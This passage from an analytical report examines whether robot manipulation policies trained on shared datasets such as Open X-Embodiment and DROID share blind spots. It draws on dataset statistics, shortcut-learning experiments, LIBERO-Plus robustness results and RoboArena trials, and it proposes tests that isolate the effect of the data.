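If two makers each pick a dataset independently, both policies fail on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of glass tasks. If they use the same dataset, its quality affects both policies, and both fail on 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 41% of glass tasks. The table gives the result over all tasks. In every row, each policy fails on an average of 30% of them.

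| Situation | Both policies fail | H |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 9% | 1.00 |
| Separate data, and glass is harder | 13% | 1.44 |
| Common data, and glass is harder | 21% | 2.33 |

Only the rise from 13% to 21% comes from sharing data. Comparing 21% with the independent rate of 9% would also attribute to the dataset the shared errors that occur because glass is difficult.

A higher H does not always mean that sharing made anyone worse off. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the case where a rare group is missing from the data. If a fraction p of cases belongs to the group, a random sample of n cases misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one recording in 1,000 shows glass, and two makers have 1,000 recordings each. Each maker has a 37% chance of having no glass, and the chance that neither has any is 0.37², or about 14%. If they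 pool their recordings, the chance that the pool of 2,000 has no glass is also about 14%. Pooling therefore leaves the risk of a joint gap unchanged and cuts each maker's own risk from 37% to 14%. Their gaps now always coincide because pooling removes the cases where only one maker lacked glass.

The calculation assumes that every recording is an independent random draw. Robot recordings are not independent, since one laboratory may supply thousands from the same few rooms. Pooling recordings from different contributors helps less when the contributors have similar habits.

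### A fair test on robots

A fair test has to compare policies trained on common data with policies trained on separate data, on the same tasks.

Researchers could train two policy designs, 1 and 2, on each of two datasets, P and Q, from different laboratories. This gives four policies: P1, P2, Q1 and Q2. The policies in the pairs P1–P2 and Q1–Q2 share training data, while those in P1–Q2 and Q1–P2 do not. Every pair combines both designs, so similarity of design cannot explain a difference between the two groups of pairs. Each policy also appears once in each group. If one dataset is worse overall, the two policies trained on it will both fail often, so researchers should also compare each pair's joint failure rate with the product of its two policies' individual failure rates.

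The test requires datasets P and Q to have different gaps. If neither dataset contains glass, all four policies may fail on it, and the test will find no effect of sharing. Researchers could create a known difference by replacing the glass recordings in one dataset with the same number of other recordings. They could also vary how much data is shared. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a way to build pairs of datasets in which a chosen proportion of each category is identical. If sharing causes joint failures, those failures should become more common as that proportion increases.

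Researchers should also train each policy several times from different random starting points. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors that come from the data from errors that come from chance in training. Retraining on the same data can remove chance errors but does little to fix errors caused by a group missing from the data. If P1 fails on glass in every training run, the cause is more likely to be the data or the task than an unlucky starting point.

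The separate-data group may even fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods and found that this is possible in theory. Suppose one policy fails on 50% of glass tasks and 10% of cloth tasks, and the other does the reverse. With equal numbers of each task and failures otherwise unrelated, they fail together on 5% of tasks, compared with the 9% expected from their overall failure rates of 30%. A maker choosing a backup would want a policy with different weaknesses, which could matter more than a slightly higher success rate.

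### From classification to physical action

Robot trials involve more chance than classifier tests. A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but a robot may lift a cup once and drop it the next time because the cup stood a centimetre further left. If a policy fails on half its attempts at every task, two copies of it could therefore fail together only 25% of the time, the same rate as two unrelated policies that each fail half the time. Researchers should repeat each task and include a pair of identical policies, to measure how much failures overlap when the policies share all their training.

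A robot's errors also build on each other. A robot that nudges a cup must then handle it in a new position, whereas a classifier's mistake does not change the next image it receives. Two policies with the same weakness might make the same small error but end differently, with one recovering and the other knocking the cup over. Scoring only the final result would hide the error they shared.

Language models on a leaderboard receive identical questions, whereas robots from different makers have different cameras and grippers. These differences can hide the effect of a gap in the shared training data. The hardware could also cause joint failures unrelated to data, for instance if neither gripper opens wide enough. Running all four policies on one type of robot would isolate the effect of the data, but a second test on the makers' own robots would be needed to show whether the effect persists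 in products.

The 12.7% baseline also has no robot equivalent, because robot tasks have no fixed list of wrong answers. Researchers could record whether each policy missed the cup, crushed it or froze, but they would have to test policies trained on separate data to learn how often such failures match by chance.

The largest obstacle may be the work of running trials. Kim and colleagues could compare models on thousands of existing answers, but each robot trial takes time and needs someone to reset the scene. With 100 tasks, the example in the table would produce about 13 joint failures with separate data and 21 with common data, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance alone.

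## What do Open X-Embodiment and DROID leave out?

Researchers can only test for a shared blind spot if they know what the shared dataset lacks. Laboratories recorded Open X-Embodiment and DROID mostly indoors, at a table, with a robot picking things up and putting them down, and the clearest gaps in both datasets follow from this. It is harder to tell whether they have too few glass cups, because the published counts list objects by name, and the names rarely include the material.

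### Sixty datasets from other projects

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them to a common format. The laboratories had recorded the data for their own research, so nobody planned what the combined collection should cover.

The Franka, a popular research arm, appears in the most datasets and the most visually distinct scenes, but the xArm and Google's robot supply the most recordings because each appears in a few very large datasets. A policy trained equally on every recording would get much of its data from a few laboratories and much less from the Franka's many scenes.

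O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to extract the actions and objects from the robots' instructions. Most skills were forms of picking up and placing, and wiping and assembling were among the rarer ones. The objects included appliances, food and utensils.

A dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety, as the counts in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) show. The paper counts each different verb in the instructions as a task, and counts a scene as new only if the robot's surroundings change substantially. The datasets in the first four rows of the table are parts of Open X-Embodiment.

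| Dataset | Recordings | Verbs | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt and MT-Opt | 800,000 | 2 | 1 |
| RT-1 | 130,000 | 2 | 2 |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,100 | 82 | 24 |
| BC-Z | 26,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Open X-Embodiment, all parts | 1.4 million | 217 | 311 |
| DROID | 76,000 | 86 | 564 |

A policy can depend heavily on one dataset in the pool. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on skills that appear in the Bridge data, which came from a different arm, but not in the data from Google's robot. A large policy trained on the pooled data succeeded 75.8% of the time. Without Bridge, success fell to 42.8%, compared with 27.3% for a version whose only robot data came from Google's robot, so the other laboratories' recordings made up for only part of the loss.

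### One arm in 564 scenes

DROID's developers planned its coverage from the start. Fifty people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe recorded it over 12 months. They all used the same equipment: a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper, mounted on a wheeled desk, with two cameras on tripods and one on the robot's wrist.

A collector began each session by moving the robot to a new place, setting up the cameras and typing in all the tasks the scene allowed. Software then chose one at random for each recording, so that collectors would not keep to the easy ones. It also occasionally prompted them to change the lighting, nudge the desk or swap some objects. They typically made up to 100 recordings, or about 20 minutes of data, before moving on.

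DROID contains 350 hours of successful recordings. Its 564 scenes come from 52 buildings, or about 11 per building. Two corners of the same kitchen can count as two scenes, so the dataset covers fewer than 564 separate places.

The variety of scenes in DROID does seem to help. Khazatsky and colleagues trained policies on a few demonstrations of a task plus 7,362 DROID recordings, drawn either from 20 scenes or from the whole dataset. When they changed the tasks, for example by adding objects absent from the demonstrations, the policies trained on the more varied recordings performed better.

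DROID uses the same robot throughout, so a policy trained only on this dataset has no examples of a different gripper, or of a second arm holding a jar while the first unscrews the lid.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for the same dataset can differ by a factor of more than eight. Open X-Embodiment had more than 1 million recordings in the 2023 paper and 1.4 million in Khazatsky and colleagues' count the following year. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.4 million. The totals differ mainly because O'Neill and colleagues kept adding datasets after their first experiments.

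For DROID, the difference comes from failed attempts. Khazatsky and colleagues count 76,000 successes and leave out roughly 16,000 failures, although they released both. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) list 92,000 recordings, matching the combined total, but only 138 hours of robot activity, compared with the original 350. They warn that they report only the data they could collect and verify, but that doesn't explain why more recordings would add up to fewer hours.

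Datasets are also counted in different units. The paper on RH20T, another robot dataset, reports 110,000 recordings because it counts each camera's video separately. Khazatsky and colleagues count each attempt once and get 13,000 for the same dataset. O'Neill and colleagues found 527 "skills" in Open X-Embodiment, while counting verbs gives 217 "tasks". A buyer therefore learns very little from a robot maker's claim to have trained on a million recordings unless the maker also gives the dataset version and the unit.

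### How varied the recordings are

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* proposes two measures of variety and applies them to the sub-datasets of Magic Soup++. For the visual measures, the researchers took the first image of each recording and ran it through pretrained image models, which turn each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images have vectors close together. The similarity of two vectors u and v is e^(−t‖u − v‖²). It is 1 if the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by t.

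Diversity describes the variety within one sub-dataset:

Diversity = 1 ÷ E[e^(−t‖u − v‖²)]

where E is the average over pairs of images from that sub-dataset. Suppose a laboratory records equally often in k rooms, that all images of a room look identical, and that different rooms look nothing alike. Two random images show the same room with probability 1/k, so the average similarity is 1/k and the diversity is k. The measure is roughly a count of the different-looking scenes in a dataset.

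Disparity describes how far apart the sub-datasets are:

Disparity = m(m − 1) ÷ Σ E[e^(−t‖u − v‖²)]

where m is the number of sub-datasets, the sum runs over every ordered pair of different sub-datasets, and u and v now come from the two members of the pair. If two laboratories recorded in the same k rooms, disparity would also be k, so disparity divided by diversity would be 1. If they had no rooms in common, the ratio would be far higher. The paper uses this ratio to measure how fragmented a collection is.

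Every sub-dataset was much less diverse than ordinary image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID's diversity was several orders of magnitude lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DROID, because one of the image collections, iNaturalist, covers thousands of species that kitchen robots won't need to recognise. Photographs of the homes and workplaces where companies plan to sell robots would be a more useful benchmark.

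Images from different sub-datasets also rarely match closely, though they don't differ very much. When the researchers set t high, so that only near-identical images counted as similar, disparity was higher than for the image collections. When they set t low, disparity was lower than for the image collections, because nearly every laboratory had filmed a table in a room.

The instructions follow a similar pattern. Of 182,158 distinct tasks in Open X-Embodiment, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the possible pairs of sub-datasets share a task. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than 10 tasks, so a few sub-datasets must supply nearly all the tasks. Exact matching exaggerates the separation, though, since two laboratories can word the same task differently. By the similarity measure, instructions from different laboratories were closer together than texts from different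 image collections, because so many of the instructions involve picking and placing or opening and closing.

Neither measure can detect a missing physical interaction. An image from the start of a recording doesn't show whether a cup later slipped, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure variety in the positions of target objects or the ways of grasping them. A dataset that showed one plastic cup in a thousand kitchens would score very well on both.

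### What the recordings rarely show

Long tasks are scarce in both datasets. DROID's 350 hours average about 17 seconds per successful recording. Recordings in nine Open X-Embodiment datasets average only 4 seconds by Zholus and colleagues' figures, although these include many short attempts that robots made automatically. In *RoboBrain*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2025) broke recordings from 23 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets into basic actions, and the most frequent were "pick", "move", "reach", "lift" and "place". Clearing a kitchen takes dozens of these actions, and the robot also has to keep track of what it has already done, which it can't practise with very short recordings.

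The evidence on materials is weaker. The Open X-Embodiment and DROID papers both identified objects from the written instructions, and "pick up the cup" doesn't specify whether the cup is glass, paper or steel, or whether it is full. Counting the transparent objects or liquids in the datasets would require examining the images. GRASP Lab found that marker pens make up a sixth of the objects in DROID, which suggests that a few small, rigid things account for a large share. Heavy and bulky objects are probably rare in DROID, since its single arm cannot lift anything that takes two hands, but the dataset has no weight measurements to confirm this.

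Almost all the scenes are indoors. Khazatsky and colleagues sorted DROID's scenes into ten types, such as offices, kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and hallways, none of them outdoors, and checked the leftover scenes for any major category they had missed. DROID's robot also works from a desk that people push from place to place, so the dataset has no examples of it climbing stairs or walking to another room, and probably few of it picking things up off the floor. Open X-Embodiment does include four-legged robots, but *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* describes its scenes as usually confined to indoor tabletops.

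Recordings of failed attempts exist, but developers tend to discard them. Khazatsky and colleagues excluded DROID's failures from their own training, and Ji and colleagues discarded failed tasks when they selected data from Open X-Embodiment. This makes sense for imitation, because a policy that copies failures learns to fail. But the training data then includes few of the situations the policy's own mistakes will create, such as a cup lying on its side. Some successful recordings must contain recoveries, where the operator drops the cup and picks it up again, but DROID's collectors marked only whether the whole attempt succeeded. QT-Opt and MT-Opt probably contain many more failures, since robots gathered that data by following scripts and partly trained policies, but they did so in a single scene.

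DROID records video from three cameras and the positions and speeds of the arm and gripper, but not touch or force. A policy trained on it can learn that a paper cup needs a gentle grip only from seeing the cup buckle or from how far the gripper closed. Pooling data can remove further information. To train one policy on many robots, Open X-Embodiment kept one camera view from each dataset and reduced every movement to seven numbers: the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper, or the rates at which these change. The policy would not have received any force measurements a laboratory had made.

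People are also largely missing, at least from DROID, and this was deliberate. Khazatsky and colleagues list the operator appearing on camera among the common mistakes their procedure was meant to prevent. Keeping operators out of view stops a policy from relying on someone who won't be there when the robot works alone, but it also removes the person most likely to be near the robot. Some of the older data does include people, such as an Open X-Embodiment sub-dataset from a Berkeley laboratory in which the background changes as people move things around. Such footage is unlikely to teach a robot to hand someone a cup or to stop when a child reaches across the table.

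### Which gaps newer datasets fill

AgiBot World, the public dataset that supplied part of GR00T N1's training data, fills several of these gaps. According to Shi and colleagues, it has more than 1 million recordings of two-armed tasks, all from one type of robot. Zholus and colleagues list a portion with 167,500 recordings, which average 59 seconds. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) describes 217 tasks in homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices.

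It still concentrates on a few skills. Shi and colleagues sampled 10% of the recordings from every task and found that 59.2% of the sample involved picking, placing, grasping, pouring or folding, though pouring and folding at least add liquids and cloth.

Much of AgiBot World may also be repetition. Wu and Gao wanted varied video for training a world model, so they removed recordings that showed nearly the same scene and movement as another. They also removed clips that were too short, had a moving camera or did not show enough of the robot. They kept 65,720 of AgiBot World's 1,003,672 recordings, or 6.5%, and 28.8% of DROID. The share removed overstates the repetition because it includes clips removed for other reasons. But they applied the filters to both datasets, and the difference fits their remark that most AgiBot clips cover almost the same environments or tasks.

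Repetition matters because a policy seems to gain more from new scenes than from more recordings of familiar ones. Shi and colleagues pretrained the same policy on three selections from AgiBot World, each a tenth of the dataset, then fine-tuned it on four tasks such as folding shorts and making a sandwich. The policy averaged 0.33 out of 1 when the selection covered only a tenth of the scenes, 0.36 when it covered the tenth of tasks most relevant to the test, and 0.46 when it sampled from every task.

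A lack of different robot arms may do less harm than it appears to. AgiBot World has only one type of robot, yet Shi and colleagues found that policies pretrained on it adapted to other robots about as well as, or better than, policies pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. A lack of different rooms therefore looks more serious.

The next table compares AgiBot World with other large datasets that developers now use. It is based on descriptions by Wu and Gao and by Zholus and colleagues. RH20T and EPIC-Kitchens are older than the rest.

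| Dataset | What it adds | What stays narrow |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | Longer tasks with two arms; shops, restaurants and factories | One type of robot; many similar recordings |
| RH20T | Cutting, pouring, folding and assembly | Tabletops |
| AIROA-MoMa | A robot that drives between rooms | One type of robot |
| InternData-A1 | 630,000 simulated recordings in 227 scenes | Indoors; 18 skills; no real physics |
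| RoboCasa365 | Simulated tasks averaging 54 seconds, with an arm on a mobile base | No real physics |
| EgoDex | People tying shoelaces and folding laundry | Tabletops; human hands only |
| EPIC-Kitchens | People cooking without a script in 45 homes | Kitchens; human hands only |

Together, these datasets cover soft objects, liquids, longer tasks and movement between rooms much better than DROID does. Wu and Gao describe no outdoor settings. The hands in the human video belong to the person wearing the camera, who is doing the task, so the video doesn't show a robot how to work around somebody else.

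This affects which policy to use for comparison. A researcher who suspects that DROID-trained policies fail at two-handed tasks because DROID has none could compare them with a policy trained on AgiBot World. That comparison would be much less useful for failures on a garden path, because neither dataset appears to include data from one.

A new dataset also fills a gap only if developers keep the relevant recordings. Wu and Gao wanted footage from a fixed camera, so their filters tended to remove recordings in which a robot or a person moves through a building. They kept 3,712 of AIROA-MoMa's 25,469 recordings and 7,554 of EPIC-Kitchens' 89,977. They have released the filtered data, and developers who train on it will get fewer examples of moving between rooms than they would expect from the original datasets' names.

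## Do robots trained on the same demonstrations make the same mistakes?

Sometimes they do. In one simulated test, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment all made the same wrong movement, and controlled experiments show how pooled recordings can cause such mistakes. But policies trained on the same demonstrations can also have very different weaknesses. The main experiments do not compare policies trained on the same data with policies trained on separate data, so they can't show how many joint failures come from sharing data.

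### Three policies and a coke can

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* gives the clearest example of a shared mistake. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment all consistently reached for a coke can instead. The spoon task appears in the Bridge sub-dataset, while the coke task appears only in RT-1, another sub-dataset with just two scenes.

The researchers attribute this to the policies relying on the scene's appearance instead of the instruction. If a certain counter and camera angle appear only with RT-1's tasks, a policy can match RT-1's movements in training without using the instruction. This causes problems only when someone asks for a different task in a similar-looking scene.

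The policies could have failed in many ways, for example by missing the spoon or freezing, so their agreement on one wrong action is notable. But this is a single example, and the researchers had no policy trained without RT-1 for comparison. The test also took place in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the Bridge and RT-1 scenes. If SIMPLER renders spoons badly, any policy might overlook the spoon and reach for the can.

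Another experiment in the same paper makes it less likely that bad rendering is the whole explanation. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful runs from SIMPLER (116 in RT-1 scenes and 126 in Bridge scenes), so that the training and test images came from the same simulator. They then gave π0 unfamiliar combinations of scene and instruction. People who watched the videos judged that it took the shortcut every time.

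The evidence would be much weaker if the three policies had merely failed at the same tasks, because policies that fail at nearly every task will share most of their failures whatever data they trained on. In a master's thesis, for example, Jacobs (2025) tested Octo, OpenVLA and RT-1-X, another policy trained on Open X-Embodiment, in a new simulator and found that they generally couldn't do the tasks without fine-tuning.

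### How pooling links a task to a camera angle

Suppose one laboratory films a robot lifting cups, with the camera always on the left, and another films a robot stacking plates, with the camera always on the right. In their pooled recordings, the camera angle perfectly predicts the task. Neither laboratory made a mistake, and neither could have found the problem by checking its own data.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* measures such links with *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Let u stand for what should determine the robot's movement, such as the instruction and the object's position. Let v stand for what should not, such as the camera angle and the background. The entropy H(u) measures how varied u is, and equals log₂n bits if u has n equally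 likely values. The strength of the link is

I = 2 × (mutual information between u and v) ÷ (H(u) + H(v))

which is 0 if u and v are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

Now take two sub-datasets of equal size with no tasks or camera angles in common, and assume that tasks and angles are unrelated within each one. The camera angle then reveals which laboratory made a recording and nothing more about the task. Telling two equally likely laboratories apart takes 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1. The entropy of u in the pool is the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which laboratory it was, and the same holds for v. Substituting these values gives

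I = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets.

If each laboratory has one task and one camera angle, all four entropies are 0, so C is 0 and I is 1. If each laboratory has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, each entropy is log₂4, or 2 bits, so C is 8 and I is 4/12, or 1/3.

Variety within each laboratory therefore weakens the link but doesn't remove it. In the second case, the camera angle still narrows the pool's eight tasks to four, and the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them. If the instruction names one of the other four, which the policy hasn't practiced from that angle, it might do a familiar task instead.

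Overlap between laboratories can remove the link between task and angle, but only if they use either the tasks or the angles in the same proportions. The paper derives an upper limit on I that reaches 0 when the laboratories have all their tasks and angles in common, but this limit doesn't hold in general because it ignores how often each laboratory uses them. Suppose two laboratories both film cups and plates from the left and the right. One films cups 90% of the time and, independently, uses the left camera 90% of the time. The other does each only 10% of the time. Although they share every task and angle, 82% of the cup recordings in the pool come from the left.

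Links between the task and its surroundings can also arise within a single sub-dataset. In the Berkeley sub-dataset with people in the background, their movements happened to coincide with changes of task. In CMU Stretch, the robot did different tasks in different scenes. Language Table also has separate clusters of images, but the researchers judged them harmless because they came from occasional lighting changes unrelated to the task.

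The researchers suggest that a policy relies on the camera angle, even when the instruction predicts the movement just as well, because training favours whichever input differs most between sub-datasets. They show that the first training steps of a simple linear model put more weight on an input whose values differ more between the two sub-datasets. In Open X-Embodiment, images from different laboratories differ more than instructions do, so a policy would tend to learn the scene first. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, since real policies are far more complex than a linear model.

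### Experiments that break the link

To test the theory, the researchers built training sets in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a Franka arm. Each task was to put a bowl on a red plate, with the bowl starting in a different place. Half of each training set showed one group of starting positions from one range of camera angles, and the other half showed different positions from a different range. The researchers then swapped the pairings, so a policy relying on the camera angle would reach for the wrong place.

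They tried this with three policies: Diffusion Policy, which uses images but no instructions; MiniVLA, a smaller model with OpenVLA's basic structure; and π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. When the ranges of angles were narrow and far apart, all three relied on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together led to some successes. Because the researchers changed the demonstrations and kept each policy's design the same, this is good evidence that the structure of the data caused the failures. The results also show that quite different designs can learn the same shortcut, and that π0's broad pretraining did not prevent it.

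More variety can make the problem worse. When the researchers raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. A laboratory that moves its camera whenever it starts a new task would create the same pairing by accident. DROID's random choice of tasks within each scene should weaken the link between task and camera angle, although each scene still had its own list of tasks.

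The researchers repeated the test on a real arm, using two cameras and two bags on a table. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the robot putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of it putting a snack bag on the plate, all from the right. After fine-tuning on these, π0 often ignored the instruction and picked the bag paired with that camera in training. When the researchers swapped the cameras, it succeeded only 20% of the time.

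They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%, and π0 stopped using the shortcut. Each bag still appeared from only one camera, so π0 must have learned from the third object that the camera angle doesn't determine the task. Part of the gain may also have come from simply having more training data.

In a separate version, the researchers used an image generator to show each existing demonstration from the other camera's position, without recording anything new. Success rose to 55%. This supports the idea that the link was the problem, because the robot's recorded movements had not changed. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only ten trials per condition.

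The researchers also tried swapping objects between images. They trained π0 to pick up a banana in scenes with a yellow tablecloth, filmed by one camera, and a watermelon in scenes without the tablecloth, filmed by another. Software then cut each fruit out of its images, filled in the background and pasted in the other fruit. The policy's shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25, where 1 means that it clearly took the shortcut in every trial.

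Another remedy works on a policy that is already trained. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, by several of the same researchers, compares the movements a policy predicts from the original image with those it predicts when software hides the target object. Any movement the policy still predicts with the object hidden probably comes from the background, so the method makes the policy less likely to choose it. The method does not need access to the policy's weights, and the paper tests it on OpenVLA, Octo and π0.

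These remedies affect whether several makers' robots keep making the same mistake. Two makers that train on the same pool might start with the same shortcut, but if one adds recordings that connect the camera angles, only the other's robots will keep it. The experiments covered a handful of objects, and the researchers did not try the remedies on the whole of Open X-Embodiment or identify which shortcuts policies learn from it.

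### Same demonstrations, different weaknesses

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied policy failures more broadly by taking ten open policies that did well on LIBERO and changing one feature of the test at a time. LIBERO comes with 50 demonstrations per task, and the policies' high scores on the original tasks suggest that developers had tuned all ten on these demonstrations.

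The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for nine of the policies. The tenth was another version of OpenVLA-OFT, which is a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 77 |
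| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95 | 17 | 44 | 73 | 68 | 93 | 51 | 72 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 61 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
| π0-FAST | 86 | 66 | 25 | 63 | 73 | 68 | 76 | 70 |
| Nora | 88 | 4 | 41 | 67 | 31 | 51 | 18 | 64 |
| WorldVLA | 79 | 0 | 30 | 44 | 29 | 15 | 12 | 39 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 72 | 59 | 80 | 25 | 34 |
| RIPT-VLA | 98 | 58 | 37 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 74 | 77 |

The policies share one clear weakness. Every policy lost between 45 and 88 percentage points when the arm started in a different pose. A narrow set of starting poses in the demonstrations could explain this.

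Moving the camera hurt all the policies too, but the loss ranged from 19 points for π0-FAST to 91 for UniVLA. The new position could be up to twice as far from the scene, or well round to the side. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time with a camera on the robot's wrist and 17% without one. π0-FAST did far better than π0 when the camera moved, although the two differ mainly in how they produce movements. If these policies did train on the same demonstrations, something besides the demonstrations also affected how badly they failed.

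Even so, the demonstrations matter. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting and layouts. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with moved cameras, but only from 22% to 30% with changed starting poses, a weakness all the policies shared.

These scores are from 2025, and newer policies may do better. The tests changed one feature at a time, whereas a new kitchen differs from the training scenes in many ways. When Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than expected from the effect of each change alone.

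These success rates do not show whether policies failed on the same tasks. With moved cameras, OpenVLA-OFT and π0-FAST could have failed together on 0% to 34% of the tasks. Nora and UniVLA each failed on 96% of the tasks, so they failed together on at least 92%, but independent failures would also overlap on 92%.

The scores of OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA never differ by more than 3 points in any column, possibly because one model is derived from the other or because the two had similar training. It would be fairly easy to check whether they also fail on the same tasks, since the policies are public and simulated trials don't need anyone to reset the scene.

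Researchers should be careful with the benchmark's difficulty ratings. Fei and colleagues sorted its 10,030 tasks into five levels by how well four of the policies did on them, so a blind spot common to all four would make the affected tasks look hard.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

The policies in LIBERO-Plus seem to cope fairly well with reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points. Fei and colleagues suspected that it was not using the instructions much, so they removed them. On a group of tasks that involve picking out one object among several, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without instructions, so the scene must have been enough to identify the task. On longer tasks, removing the instructions hurt performance much more.

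Next, they asked the policies to pick up a different object, such as the tomato sauce in a scene where the original instruction was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to go for the original object. This is the same mistake as the one with the coke can, in a different set of tasks. The LIBERO demonstrations paired each of these scenes with one goal, so a policy could learn the goal from the scene instead of the instruction.

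In both cases, users would see the robot do the wrong task without hesitating, and robots from two brands with the same tendency might even pick up the same wrong object.

The wording of instructions in shared data is also narrow. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues examined four parts of Open X-Embodiment and three other collections in *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*. They used language models to turn each instruction into a vector, then counted how many independent directions they needed to capture 95% of the variation. With one model, RT-1 needed 27 and Bridge 115, compared with 393 for a standard collection of English text. Negations such as "don't" and conditions such as "if" each appeared in fewer than 2% of the instructions in the robot datasets.

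Wanna and colleagues then reworded ten LIBERO tasks to avoid the datasets' usual verbs and sentence patterns. For example, they changed "put both the cream cheese box and the butter in the basket" to a sentence that began with "in the basket". OpenVLA's success rate fell from 66% to 32%.

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions also hurt OpenVLA's performance far more than OpenVLA-OFT's, although the two have the same pretraining. Repetitive instructions can therefore lead one policy to depend on the exact wording and another to ignore the instruction. A test that only rewords instructions would make the second policy look better, even though it may be the one that fetches the wrong object.

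### Seven policies on 612 real tasks

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the best source of evidence on real robots. It tested seven DROID-trained policies at seven universities, using DROID's standard robot setup. An evaluator arranged a scene, chose a task and ran two of the policies without knowing which they were. The evaluator then ran the other five on the same task and scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100. The 612 tasks produced 4,284 trials.

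All seven policies tended to do better at pushing, simple opening and closing, and picking and placing than at other tasks. They often failed when they had to use a tool, handle cloth, align things precisely or follow several steps. When asked to wipe, scoop or fold, they frequently made only part of the movement or froze.

These common failures fit the gaps in DROID, but folding a towel is also harder than moving a block, and the list of failures doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

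Differences between the policies are more informative, because all of them trained on DROID. Policies that produce movements piece by piece, much as a language model produces words, were better at picking, stacking and sorting because they followed instructions more precisely. Diffusion-based policies did well at sliding and wiping but often made mistakes when the instruction named a particular object. Policies with a cruder encoding of movements did badly at nearly everything and often didn't move. A buyer who wants a backup might therefore gain something from a policy with a different design, even one trained on the same recordings.

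GRASP Lab suggested that π0 learned from DROID's recordings to freeze with its gripper on a drawer handle, but the recordings cannot be the whole explanation. In RoboArena, π0-FAST-DROID also had trouble with handles and with closing drawers, while competing policies that had also learned from DROID completed the same tasks more reliably. This comparison comes from a report that a language model wrote from the evaluators' comments, although Atreya and colleagues found that most of the report's claims about π0-FAST-DROID matched the results.

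The paper set out to rank the seven policies, and it does not report how many tasks all seven failed or how many any two failed together. Those failures could be counted from the trials, because every policy attempted every task, and the answer would be fairly precise. At the rates in the earlier glass example, 612 tasks would produce about 80 joint failures with separate data and 129 with common data, a difference too large to be due to chance.

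The ranking method itself assumes away the effect in question. It sorts tasks into hidden groups by difficulty and estimates the chance that policy A succeeds and policy B fails as

P(A succeeds, B fails) = Σ νₜ × qₐₜ × (1 − q_bₜ)

where νₜ is the share of tasks in group t, and qₐₜ and q_bₜ are the two policies' chances of success in that group. Multiplying the chances treats the policies as independent once the method has accounted for difficulty. Atreya and colleagues justify this by pointing out that one policy's performance does not affect the other's. That is true of the trials, but two policies can still fail for the same reason without affecting each other.

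A count of joint failures would still not isolate DROID's influence. All seven policies derive from PaliGemma, a general model for images and text, either directly or through π0, which is built on it. If they all mistook a stapler for a roll of tape, the mistake could just as easily come from the images PaliGemma was trained on as from DROID's recordings. Evaluators could also choose any tasks they liked, so the share of tasks that every policy failed would partly reflect how difficult the chosen tasks were.

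### How to isolate the effect of the data

None of these studies compares policies trained on the same demonstrations with policies trained on different ones. The LIBERO experiments in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* come closest because they deliberately vary the demonstrations, and a small change would make them a direct test.

Researchers could use the four-policy test described earlier, with training sets P and Q that have the same bowl positions, camera angles and number of recordings. P would show near bowls from the left and far bowls from the right, and Q would do the reverse. The tests would cover every combination of position and angle.

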